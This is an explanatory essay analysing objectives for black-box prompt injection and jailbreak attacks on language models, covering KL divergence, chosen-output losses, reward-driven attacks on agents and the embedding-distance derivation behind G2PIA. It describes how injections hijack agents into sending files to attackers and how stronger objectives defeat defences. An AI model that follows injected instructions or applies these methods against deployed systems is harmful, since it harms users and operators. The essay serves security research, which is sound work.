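# Choosing attack objectives for black-box prompt injection on language models

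## Prompt injection, what the attacker can see, and the measures used

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which the attacker adds text to the model's input so that the output departs from what the user or developer asked for. The term dates from 2022. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications in every edition of its list since 2023 (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026). *SoK*, the survey that reports this ranking, covers how attackers construct the injected text. It also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections.

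Anyone who builds a prompt injection attack has to choose the words to add. Many use rules of thumb. Others search for text that maximises or minimises a chosen quantity, called the attack objective. Choosing an objective is harder for an attacker who cannot look inside the model. For this case, *Goal-guided Generative Prompt Injection Attack on Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's outputs on the original input and on the altered one. The paper uses this objective to derive G2PIA, an attack that inserts a generated sentence without sending the target model any trial inputs.

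### What a language model computes

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), an example model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After "all", "the" has probability 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, each given the text before it, gives the probability of the whole reply. This is usually written p(y|x), the probability of output y given input x. Zhang and colleagues simplify this by treating a reply as a single choice from a very long list of texts.

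In a working product, x usually contains more than what the user typed. The developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software silently places before the user's words. An agent, meaning a model that can call tools such as email or a calendar, also takes in documents, web pages and whatever the tools return. A chat template then joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, with special markers where each message begins and ends. The model's architecture does not separate the developer's instructions from a tool's output, and Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers distinguish the two.

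Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never executes a user's data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they only ever predict the next token. Developers train models to rank their sources, with the system prompt above the user's message and retrieved documents at the bottom, but this ranking is a learned tendency, and an attacker can try to find text that defeats it.

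### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Suppose a company offers a translation tool whose system prompt tells the model to translate whatever it receives. A user types a request for computer code, and the tool writes the code instead of translating the request.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the system reads for someone else. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job description. One applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies. The recruiter is harmed despite having typed nothing unusual. *Not what you’ve signed up for* (2023) drew attention to this kind of attack when most work on adversarial prompts still assumed that the attacker was the user.

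Both examples insert an instruction, and Damianakis and Psounis include this in their definition, which requires the attacker to construct the text so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority. G2PIA does not fit this definition, because Zhang and colleagues say they insert confusing text without attack instructions, in the hope that the model will get the original question wrong. A broader definition, any added text that makes the output depart from what someone asked for, covers both kinds. But it also groups two different failures, since a model that gets distracted by a stray sentence will not necessarily follow an attacker's instructions.

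A jailbreak aims to get content that the model's safety training rules out in every setting, such as help with a biological weapon, whereas an injection often asks for something ordinary that conflicts with the instructions in force. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a company's pricing algorithm, which an agent might properly reveal in an internal audit but not elsewhere. A model that resists every jailbreak can therefore still follow an injected instruction.

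Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal but an injection by its mechanism, which is overriding trusted instructions. Under these definitions a single attack can be both, so the attacker's aim alone is not always enough to classify it. Hidden text on a web page that pushes an assistant into producing forbidden content would be both. A forbidden request sent to a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override.

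### What the attacker sees and what the attacker wants

An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, has white-box access. The term "black-box" is used more loosely. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, applies it to an attacker with minimal knowledge of the system and sometimes none, whereas Hofer and colleagues reserve it for someone who can send the model inputs and read its replies. NIST's wider sense is more useful here because the attackers it covers differ in ways that determine which objectives they can measure.

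| The attacker sees | What this allows |
|---|---|
| Weights | Calculating how each change of wording would shift the output |
| Output probabilities | Sending trial inputs and measuring small shifts, even when the reply stays the same |
| Reply text only | Sending trial inputs, judging the replies and keeping what works |
| Nothing | Fixing the text in advance, from rules, theory or tests on another model |

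An attack made under the conditions in the last row is query-free, meaning that the attacker doesn't query the target while developing it. The attacker may still do a great deal of computing on a surrogate model, which they can inspect and use as a stand-in for the target. NIST describes attacks of this sort, in which the attacker optimises against the surrogate and then tries the result on the real target. Some researchers train the surrogate on the target's own answers, which requires querying the target, and others do not.

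A query-free attacker may also know a lot about the input. G2PIA writes a sentence to suit the clean question, so the attacker must already have that question. Someone who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know what the next visitor will ask. Hofer and colleagues treat knowledge of the input as a separate axis, and distinguish attacks tuned to one known task from attacks meant to work across many.

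The attacker's aim is separate from their access. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces a specific output or action that the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the output becomes wrong or different in any way. Zhang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success. Hofer and colleagues require the agent to carry out a specified action, such as sending a particular email, and verify this by checking the state of the simulated environment afterwards.

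Both targeted and untargeted attacks are possible with full knowledge of a model or with none. DeepFool, a method from image recognition, uses full knowledge of a classifier to push a picture into any wrong category. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) also needs the model's weights, but it searches for tokens that make one chosen reply likely. G2PIA is untargeted and requires no knowledge of the target model. The job applicant with the doctored CV has no knowledge of the model either, but wants one particular result.

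The CV also shows that an attack can be both heuristic and query-free. A heuristic attack comes from rules of thumb rather than a stated objective, and many such rules can be applied without querying the target. For example, an attacker could copy one of the stock injection patterns named in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026): inserting a new instruction, telling the model to disregard earlier ones, tampering with the formatting that separates messages, or imitating an earlier turn of the conversation.

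Other heuristics query the target. Zhang and colleagues mark TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, as query-dependent, and two other baselines, Stress Test and CheckList, as query-free. "Heuristic" describes where the text came from, while "query-free" means that the target was not used to choose it. G2PIA and TextFooler differ in both respects, so when G2PIA beats TextFooler, the result alone cannot show that the objective made the difference.

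### Measuring a change in the output

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same set of outputs,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over every output y. For continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum, and Zhang and colleagues use that version in their proof. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit.

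The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is not symmetric. For example, a model might give the right answer to a two-answer question a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 on the clean input. After the attacker adds a sentence, it gives each answer 0.5. With the clean distribution first, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. With the altered distribution first, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511.

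The two results differ because each answer is weighted by its probability under the distribution that comes first. Zhang and colleagues put the clean distribution first, so their objective depends mostly on what happens to the answers the model would have given without the attack. An answer that was almost impossible before the attack gets almost no weight, however likely the attack makes it, and affects the objective only through the probability it takes from other answers. This objective therefore suits an untargeted attack better than a targeted one.

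An attacker needs both distributions to calculate the divergence. Output probabilities supply them directly, at least for short answers, and an attacker who sees only text could estimate them by asking the same question many times. A query-free attacker can do neither and needs a substitute that depends on the text alone. Zhang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, maximising the divergence amounts to maximising a Mahalanobis distance between the embeddings of the clean and adversarial text.

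### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that stands for a piece of text. Programs called encoders learn from large bodies of writing to produce embeddings, and texts with related meanings tend to end up with similar vectors. G2PIA uses two encoders. Word2vec has one fixed vector for each word, while BERT gives a word a different vector in each context.

The standard way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

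cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|).

The fraction multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. An earlier draft chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through an example using counts of how often a word appears near "pie", "data" and "computer". "Digital" has the counts 5, 1,683 and 1,670, and "information" has 5, 3,982 and 3,325, which gives them a cosine of 0.996. "Cherry", with counts of 442, 8 and 2, has a cosine of 0.018 with "information".

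Cosine similarity ignores vector length, while Mahalanobis distance takes it into account, so an attack that replaces the distance with a cosine loses part of what it was meant to measure. For example, the counts for "information" are about twice those for "digital", but this difference hardly affects the cosine.

An embedding is also specific to the encoder that produced it. Damianakis and Psounis map attack texts with a sentence encoder, and they explicitly do not equate its embedding space with the internal space of any target model. Similarly, an attacker who measures distances with BERT cannot assume that they carry over to GPT-4.

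### Attack success rate

For untargeted attacks on question answering, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly answered questions that become wrong. Zhang and colleagues obtain it from two accuracies:

ASR = 1 − (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy).

On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-0125-preview) answered 77.10% correctly on clean input and 43.32% under attack. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.5619, and subtracting that from 1 gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 43.81%. The paper prints its fraction for clean accuracy upside down, and its second formula for ASR divides by the whole test set, but most of its reported results follow the calculation given here.

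Dividing the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy keeps questions that the model would have missed anyway from counting toward the attack's success. It also makes weak models look fragile. On a harder mathematics set, the accuracy of the older text-davinci-003 fell from 21.33% to 11.76%, a loss of under ten percentage points. Its ASR of 44.87% is still slightly higher than that of GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K, which lost almost 34 points. ASR equals the share of right answers turned wrong only if the added text never turns a wrong answer right. Otherwise, it understates that share.

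For targeted attacks, ASR is the share of trials in which the attacker's goal is met. It is not comparable to the untargeted rate, which is also called ASR. If an injection made a model output gibberish on every question, the untargeted ASR would be 100%, but the targeted ASR for getting a particular email sent would be zero.

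## What an attack can be set to maximise

The attack success rate summarises many trials, but an attacker choosing between candidate texts needs a score for each one. On any one question an attack either works or fails, and most early candidates fail, so attackers can rarely tell from success alone which of two texts is closer to working. They therefore maximise another quantity that they expect to rise as success becomes more likely.

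Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call the quantity an attack maximises "consistent" if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They broke thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier err, and found that many evaluations of such defences had relied on an inconsistent quantity. Even a perfect search can produce a failed attack if the quantity it maximises is inconsistent. The attacker must also be able to measure the quantity, and whether they can depends on how much of the target they can see.

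Most attacks on language models maximise the probability of a chosen output, success as measured by a judge or automatic test, or the divergence between the model's outputs on the clean and altered inputs.

### The probability of a chosen output

Here the attacker writes down the reply they want and searches for text that makes it likely. For prompt injection, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, minimise the loss

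J(s) = −ln p(y* | I, D, s),

where y* is the chosen reply, I the user's instruction, D the outside material that the model reads and s the injected text. A lower loss means a more probable reply.

The loss responds to small improvements. Suppose y* has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.36 and give a loss of 1.02. If a change to s raises the first probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.84, even if the model's reply stays the same.

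The attacker rarely knows the user's request in advance, so Liu and colleagues add up the loss over several instructions and documents and look for a single s that keeps the total low. With five training examples, their attack on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, succeeded about 50% of the time, averaged across tasks and goals.

The simplest target output y* is a fixed message, such as a false security warning, followed by the token that ends a reply. Less conspicuous attacks use a different y* for each instruction, which may be either a false statement about the user's request or a fixed message followed by a genuine answer.

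Liu and colleagues search with gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a change in each token. Computing them requires the model's weights. An attacker who can see only output probabilities could still score candidates one at a time. One who sees only text would have to count how often y* appears in a sample of replies, and if it never appears, they can't tell which candidates are closer to producing it. An attacker who can't query the target can compute the loss only on a surrogate model.

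The bigger weakness is that y* is one particular text. In jailbreaks it is often just an agreeable opening, used in the expectation that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to comply. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows this failing on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model. GCG found a suffix that gave that opening a probability above 60%, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. Some of Liu and colleagues' injection targets also end partway through a reply and depend on the model to continue.

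The opposite error is also possible, because many different replies can serve the attacker equally well. Suppose the exact wording of y* has a probability of 2%, and all the replies that would achieve the same thing have a combined probability of 30%. A new injection that raises the probability of y* to 5% but lowers the combined probability to 10% scores better on the objective, even though the attack is less likely to succeed.

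Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) add in *Learning to Inject* that an agent may be generally compliant and still not do what the attacker needs. The agent has to call a particular tool with the right parameters, such as the correct email address, and making an agreeable opening more likely does not guarantee that.

### Judged or rewarded success

An attacker can avoid picking a single text by scoring whatever the model produces. Geisler and colleagues maximise the expected reward,

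E[R] = Σ p(y|x′) · R(y),

where x′ is the altered input, R(y) is a judge's score for reply y, and the sum runs over all replies. If the score equals the true probability that a reply is harmful, the expected reward equals the probability of getting a harmful reply. The chosen-output objective is a special case, in which one text has a reward of 1 and the attacker never samples any other.

Using this objective in GCG roughly doubled the success rate against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models. Against a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breaking, the rate rose from 2% to 50%. The rest of the attack was unchanged, so this is good evidence that the choice of objective can matter a great deal. However, the evidence comes from jailbreaks with access to the weights, and the result depends on the judge. A judge that wrongly labels some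 harmless replies as harmful would steer the search towards those replies.

When the target is an agent, a program can often replace the judge by checking whether the action took place. *Learning to Inject* does this without access to the target's weights or output probabilities. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which the software adds to a fixed injection template and places in, for example, an email the agent will read. AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents, then checks what the agent did. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the small model to make high-scoring suffixes more likely.

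The score for each suffix is

R = α · r_sec + β · r_util + γ · r_pref.

The security score r_sec is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's action and 0 if it did not. The utility score r_util is likewise 1 if the agent completed the user's task and 0 if it did not. An attack that scores 1 on both is harder for the user to notice.

Chen and colleagues use the comparison score r_pref because almost all early suffixes fail. The training method generates eight suffixes at a time and compares each with the group's average, so it can't learn from the security score if all eight score 0. To get r_pref, they ask a second language model whether each new suffix looks more likely to work than the best one so far, and take the probability it assigns to "yes". This probability can differ between two suffixes that both fail.

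They set α to 0.7 and β to 0.3. The comparison weight γ starts at 0.8, then drops to 0.5 after a tenth of the query budget, 0.3 after three tenths and 0.1 after half. This schedule greatly changes what the attack maximises. Suppose one suffix fails to hijack the agent but leaves the user's task intact, and has a comparison score of 0.9. Another hijacks the agent but ruins the user's task, and has a comparison score of 0.3. At the start, the failure scores 1.02 and the success 0.94. In the second half of the budget, the failure scores 0.39 and the success 0.73. The early reward is therefore inconsistent in the sense that Tramèr and colleagues describe, but it gives the attack a signal to learn from.

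The comparison score helps mainly on difficult targets. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing it cut the success rate on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, from 36.57% to 25.00%. On GPT-4.1-nano, an easier target, the rate fell only from 97.69% to 95.14%. When Chen and colleagues kept the comparisons but never updated the small model that writes the suffixes, the rates fell to 19.44% on GPT-5-nano and 88.32% on GPT-4.1-nano, so the attack needs a good search method as well as a good objective.

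To measure this reward, an attacker has to run the target up to 260 times for each pair of user task and injected task, and find out each time whether the action happened. Attackers can often detect their own success, for example because the email arrives. It is harder to know whether the user's task also succeeded, and Chen and colleagues consider this realistic mainly for attackers working on their own copy of a system and for developers testing their own products. Without that information, the reward can't include the utility term.

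Rewards can also serve untargeted attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, a separate project at the University of Delaware, change a few tokens of a text and score the result by

r = α · [C(y_true|x) − C(y_true|x′)] + (1 − α) · similarity(x, x′),

where C is the probability that the target gives to the correct label. The first part measures how far that probability falls, and the second keeps the altered text close in meaning to the original. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the attack cut the accuracy of BERT classifiers to about 2% within 20 queries per text. The researchers also tried squeezing the drop into a range from 0 to 1, and giving more weight to drops on texts where the target had been confident. Neither version was consistently better than the plain difference.

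### The divergence between clean and altered outputs

An attacker with no chosen reply, judge or correct label can still ask how much the output has changed. The divergence objective is

maximise KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x′) ) over x′,

with a limit on how far x′ may differ from x. The limit is essential, because otherwise the attacker could replace the question with an unrelated one. The model would then produce completely different output while working perfectly.

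*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) used this objective to improve classifiers. A classifier trained on few examples can learn a rule that gives nearly identical inputs different labels. To smooth the rule, the method finds the small change to each training input that disturbs the output most, then trains the model to be less sensitive to that change.

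An existing method, adversarial training, looks for the change that most reduces the probability of the correct label. This requires knowing the label, and labelled data are often scarce. Virtual adversarial training instead looks for the change r that maximises

KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + r) ), with the length of r at most ε.

An attack objective can use the model's current prediction in place of a label, so it also works on unlabelled inputs. The word "virtual" in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) refers to this substitution.

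To find r, Miyato and colleagues use the fact that the divergence is zero when r is zero and cannot go below that. Its slope at that point must therefore also be zero, so for small changes

KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is a matrix of second derivatives. H is also the Fisher information matrix, which a later attack on language models uses directly. The worst small change points in the direction that H stretches most. Computing the whole matrix would take too long, so the method starts from a random direction and uses gradients to turn it towards the worst one. A single such step was enough in their experiments. They then add the resulting divergence to the training objective as a penalty.

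Virtual adversarial training was tested on two artificial datasets, each with only 16 training points in a 100-dimensional space, and the test was repeated 50 times. For comparison, other models were trained on changes of a fixed size in random directions. Virtual adversarial training and ordinary adversarial training both made far fewer errors on new points than random changes or the other alternatives. Maximising the divergence thus found useful directions without using labels. However, the experiment measured accuracy on ordinary inputs, not how often the chosen changes made a model answer wrongly.

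*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) applied the method to text. A word cannot change by a tiny amount, so the method perturbs the word embeddings instead. The perturbed embedding may not match any real word. This is fine in training, where the software can feed any vector to the model, but an attacker typing into a chatbot can only send actual words.

### From differing answers to maximum divergence

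Zhang and colleagues present their KL objective as a new one for black-box attacks. It has the same form as the objective in virtual adversarial training, except that it limits the change in meaning instead of the length of the perturbation r. But virtual adversarial training uses the classifier's gradients to make tiny changes to the input, whereas G2PIA adds a whole sentence without querying the target model.

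Their argument begins with a clean text t, which the model answers correctly with r, and an altered text t′, which it answers with r′. The attack should keep t and t′ close in meaning while pushing r and r′ apart. They treat every possible reply as a separate class and assume the model outputs the most probable one. They also assume that each text corresponds to exactly one vector, so they can write the inputs as x and x′.

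The model's most probable reply can differ between two inputs only if at least one reply's probability differs. Zhang and colleagues correctly describe this difference in probability as a necessary condition for the model to give different outputs. They propose making different outputs more likely by maximising the KL divergence between the two distributions over replies.

The logic supports only the conclusion that the divergence must be greater than zero. Maximising it makes sense if larger divergences tend to come with more changed answers, which may be true of language models but needs separate evidence.

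The following cases, each with one right and one wrong answer, show why it does not follow automatically. Each pair gives the probability of the right answer first, and the divergence is in nats (calculated with natural logarithms).

| Clean input | Altered input | KL divergence | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0008 | Becomes wrong |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.999, 0.001 | 2.09 | Stays right |

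The second change has a KL divergence about 2,600 times that of the first, but it makes the model more certain of the right answer. Most of the divergence comes from the wrong answer's probability falling from 0.4 to 0.001. An attacker who chose between two such changes by picking the larger KL divergence would therefore choose the one that helps the user.

A small divergence is more informative, because it can rule out a changed answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a minimum for the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that approaches the KL divergence as a parameter called the order approaches 1. In that limit their result says that the top answer can change only if

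KL(altered ‖ clean) ≥ −ln( 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)² ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities on the clean input. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 the minimum is 0.02 nats, and for 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.51. So the more confident the model is, the further its output has to move. An attacker who could measure the divergence could use this to discard texts that had no chance of changing the answer. It would not tell them which of the remaining texts worked.

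Treating each reply as a separate class also means that a change in wording alone can produce a large divergence. Suppose the model answers a sum with "12" with probability 0.9 and "The answer is 12" with probability 0.1, and an added sentence reverses these probabilities. The divergence is 1.76 nats and the most probable text has changed, but both answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues begin by requiring the two replies to differ in meaning, but the argument for KL requires only that they differ as texts.

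Many chatbots sample their replies at random, so if a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, asking the same question twice will produce different answers about half the time. The reply can therefore change without any change in the probabilities.

An attacker who can see the output probabilities has a more direct objective for an untargeted attack. They can take the answer that was most probable on the clean input and maximise its strongest competitor's probability minus its own on the altered input. This difference is positive exactly when the top answer has changed. In the table it is 0.02 for the first case and −0.998 for the second, so it ranks them correctly. The probability drop from *RL-ATTACK* also ranks them correctly, at 0.02 and −0.399. Neither is harder to compute than the KL divergence.

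A query-free attacker can't measure any of these quantities on the target. KL is useful in this setting because, under suitable assumptions, it becomes a distance between embeddings. This makes KL convenient for a derivation, but it doesn't make KL a better indicator of success.

### Spoiled answers and hijacked actions

KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of outputs, not on what those outputs do. Suppose an agent initially gives a probability of 0.001 each to emailing a file to the attacker and deleting a calendar entry. An injection that raises the probability of the email to 0.9 has the same divergence as one that does this for the deletion, with everything else equal, although only the first gives the attacker the file.

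Where the lost probability goes matters much less when the aim is to spoil an answer. A mathematics question has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so the attack only needs to move enough probability away from the correct one. The added sentence must still leave the correct answer unchanged. If it supplies a relevant new fact, a large shift in the output may mean that the model responded correctly to that fact.

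A hijacked action requires a large divergence. Raising the probability of the email from 0.001 to 0.9 gives a divergence of at least 2.29 nats, with the clean distribution as the first argument, however the probabilities of the other outputs change. But an injection that makes the agent refuse, ask a question or produce gibberish can produce as large a divergence. Maximising the divergence would therefore lead to the email only by luck, whereas the chosen-output and reward objectives both specify it.

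### What the direction of the divergence changes

Miyato and colleagues put the clean distribution first in the KL divergence, as G2PIA does. The order hardly matters for very small changes, because both orders have the same second-order approximation. But in the example where the model becomes much more certain of the right answer, the divergence is 2.09 nats with the clean distribution first and 0.50 nats with the altered distribution first.

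With the clean distribution first, the objective can be written as an average over the replies that the model gives to the clean input:

KL(clean ‖ altered) = average of [ ln p(y|x) − ln p(y|x′) ].

The first term does not depend on the attack, so maximising this version means making the model's original replies as improbable as possible, on average. If 40% of those replies were wrong, the attacker can increase the divergence by eliminating the wrong ones, as in the example. The increase has no limit, because the logarithm's magnitude keeps growing as a probability approaches zero.

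This version also requires less sampling to estimate. If the target reveals the probability of a given text, the attacker can collect replies to the clean input once and then check how probable each candidate injection makes them. When the altered distribution comes first, the attacker needs new replies for every candidate.

Defenders can use the same calculation to lower the divergence instead. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that records a model's reply to a clean prompt, then trains the model to give that reply when the prompt also contains a jailbreak or a cue that invites flattery. Raising the probability of the recorded replies lowers, on average, the divergence that takes the clean distribution as its first argument, because those replies and their original probabilities stay fixed during training.

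Before an attack, a model might assign probability 0.6 to the right answer and 0.4 to the wrong one. With the altered distribution first, the KL divergence is 0.51 nats if the attack makes the model certain of the right answer and 0.92 if it makes the model certain of the wrong one. An attacker who could produce any distribution would therefore maximise the divergence by making the model certain of the wrong answer. With the clean distribution first, the divergence is infinite in both cases, so maximising it does not favour either answer.

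Reversing the order doesn't solve the problem for real attackers, who can reach only some distributions. Moving the same model's probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.49 and 0.51 changes its answer, but the divergence with the altered distribution first is only 0.025 nats, far less than the 0.50 nats from making the model more certain of the right answer.

The order matters most when an attack makes a very unlikely output common. Suppose an agent completes the user's task with probability 0.9, asks the user a question with probability 0.099 and emails the attacker with probability 0.001. Two injections each reduce the probability of completing the task to 0.1.

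| After the injection | Task, question, email | Clean first | Altered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent usually emails the attacker | 0.10, 0.011, 0.889 | 2.19 | 5.79 |
| The agent usually asks a question | 0.10, 0.899, 0.001 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

The altered-first version separates the hijack from the harmless question much more clearly, but only because the email was so unlikely on the clean input. An equally unlikely string of nonsense would score just as high. This version is highest when the model is certain to produce the reply that was least probable on the clean input, which is unlikely to be one the attacker wants.

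The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence makes no difference for G2PIA, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the outputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the same in both directions.

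## From output divergence to a distance between embeddings

A query-free attacker can embed any text on their own computer, so Zhang and colleagues look for conditions under which the divergence equals a distance between the embeddings of the clean and altered inputs. They arrive at the Mahalanobis distance twice, first by proving an exact result for Gaussian outputs in the G2PIA paper, and then by deriving an approximation that does not need Gaussian outputs in a follow-up from the same year.

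### The Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats every direction alike. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how a cloud of points spreads, which a covariance matrix S records. For two vectors x and x′, its square is

D² = (x′ − x)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x′ − x).

The inverse S⁻¹ gives more weight to a step in directions where the points vary little. Both attack papers use "Mahalanobis distance" to mean D², not its square root, and the figures below follow that usage.

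On a chart of people's heights and arm spans, each measured in standard deviations from the average, the points form a narrow ellipse rising from the lower left to the upper right, because tall people usually have long arms. If the correlation is 0.9, S has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Someone one standard deviation above average on both measures lies along the length of the ellipse, at a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05 from the centre. Someone one standard deviation above average in height but one below in arm span is at the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but lies well outside the ellipse, at a Mahalanobis distance of 20.

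### The theorem for Gaussian outputs

Zhang and colleagues put questions and answers in the same embedding space, where x is the question and y an answer. They assume that the answers follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve, with mean x and covariance S:

p(y|x) ∝ exp( −½ (y − x)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − x) ).

So an answer becomes less probable as its Mahalanobis distance from the question grows. When an attack moves the question to x′, the distribution of answers moves with it and keeps its shape.

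The KL divergence is the average of ln p(y|x) − ln p(y|x′) over answers to the clean question. Because both distributions have the same S, their normalising constants cancel, which leaves

KL = average of [ ½ (y − x′)ᵀS⁻¹(y − x′) − ½ (y − x)ᵀS⁻¹(y − x) ].

Now write d for x′ − x, so that y − x′ = (y − x) − d. The first term in the brackets expands to

½ (y − x)ᵀS⁻¹(y − x) − dᵀS⁻¹(y − x) + ½ dᵀS⁻¹d.

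The first part of this cancels against the term that the brackets subtract. The middle part averages to zero, because the answers to the clean question have mean x. Only the last part remains:

KL = ½ dᵀS⁻¹d.

The divergence is exactly half the Mahalanobis distance, however large d is, so maximising one maximises the other. If S were the matrix from the height example, two moves of equal length could produce divergences of 0.53 and 10 nats.

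The attacker still doesn't know S. The distance also grows without limit as x′ gets longer, so Zhang and colleagues restrict the length of x′ and eventually replace the distance with a rule about cosines.

### The approximation for other outputs

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models*, drop the Gaussian assumption and use the Fisher information matrix instead. This matrix measures how fast the output distribution changes as the input vector moves in each direction. To build it, take the gradient g_y = ∇ₓ ln p(y|x) for each answer y, which points in the direction that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. Then

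F = Σ p(y|x) · g_y g_yᵀ.

For a direction u of length 1, the number uᵀFu is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities change along u. It is zero if a small move along u leaves the output unchanged.

The derivation starts with a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there:

ln p(y|x + d) ≈ ln p(y|x) + g_yᵀd + ½ dᵀH_y d,

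where H_y holds the second derivatives of ln p(y|x). Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL ≈ −( Σ p(y|x) g_y )ᵀ d − ½ dᵀ( Σ p(y|x) H_y ) d.

The first sum is zero. Each p(y|x) g_y is the gradient of the probability p(y|x), and since the probabilities always add up to 1, their gradients add up to 0. For the second sum, differentiating ln p(y|x) twice gives

H_y = ∇²p(y|x) / p(y|x) − g_y g_yᵀ.

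After weighting by p(y|x), the first part again adds up to zero, and the second adds up to −F. This gives the approximation that virtual adversarial training also relies on:

KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd.

Zhang and colleagues write this proof with integrals, for continuous outputs. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the attack papers, repeats the proof with sums, so it also covers discrete outputs. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which presents a method for finding which input tokens influence a prediction, uses the same expansion for a language model's next token. The paper also points out that F is the exact curvature of the divergence at zero change, even though calculating F takes only first derivatives.

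The approximation has the same form as the Gaussian theorem, with F in place of S⁻¹. For Gaussian outputs, g_y = S⁻¹(y − x), so F equals S⁻¹ and the approximation is exact. For other outputs, F generally varies with x.

In *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, Martin and Elster (2019) differentiate by a network's weights instead of its input and use the resulting matrix to detect altered images. This matrix has the same formula but measures how much the output depends on the weights, so an attacker could not use it to choose an input.

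### The direction that changes the output most

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, had already used this approximation to attack image classifiers. They look for the change d that maximises dᵀFd while keeping the squared length of d at a small value ε.

The solution is an eigenvector of F, a direction that F stretches without turning. Its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Any change d is a sum of components along the eigenvectors, and dᵀFd adds up the squared size of each component multiplied by its eigenvalue. Since the squared sizes must total ε, dᵀFd is largest when d lies entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ. The divergence is then about ½λε.

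This leaves the sign of d undecided, because d and −d give the same value of dᵀFd. One of them may make the classifier more certain of the correct label, so Zhao and colleagues check whether the classifier's loss has risen and reverse the change if it hasn't.

For a large image, F is too big to compute, so they start from a random direction and repeatedly multiply it by F to approach the top eigenvector, much as virtual adversarial training does. Each multiplication needs only the gradients g_y. On the small images of CIFAR-10, this took 0.28 seconds, compared with 1.49 for computing all the eigenvectors. On ImageNet, where the full calculation was impossible, it took 48 seconds, or 3 when they sampled the classes instead of using every one.

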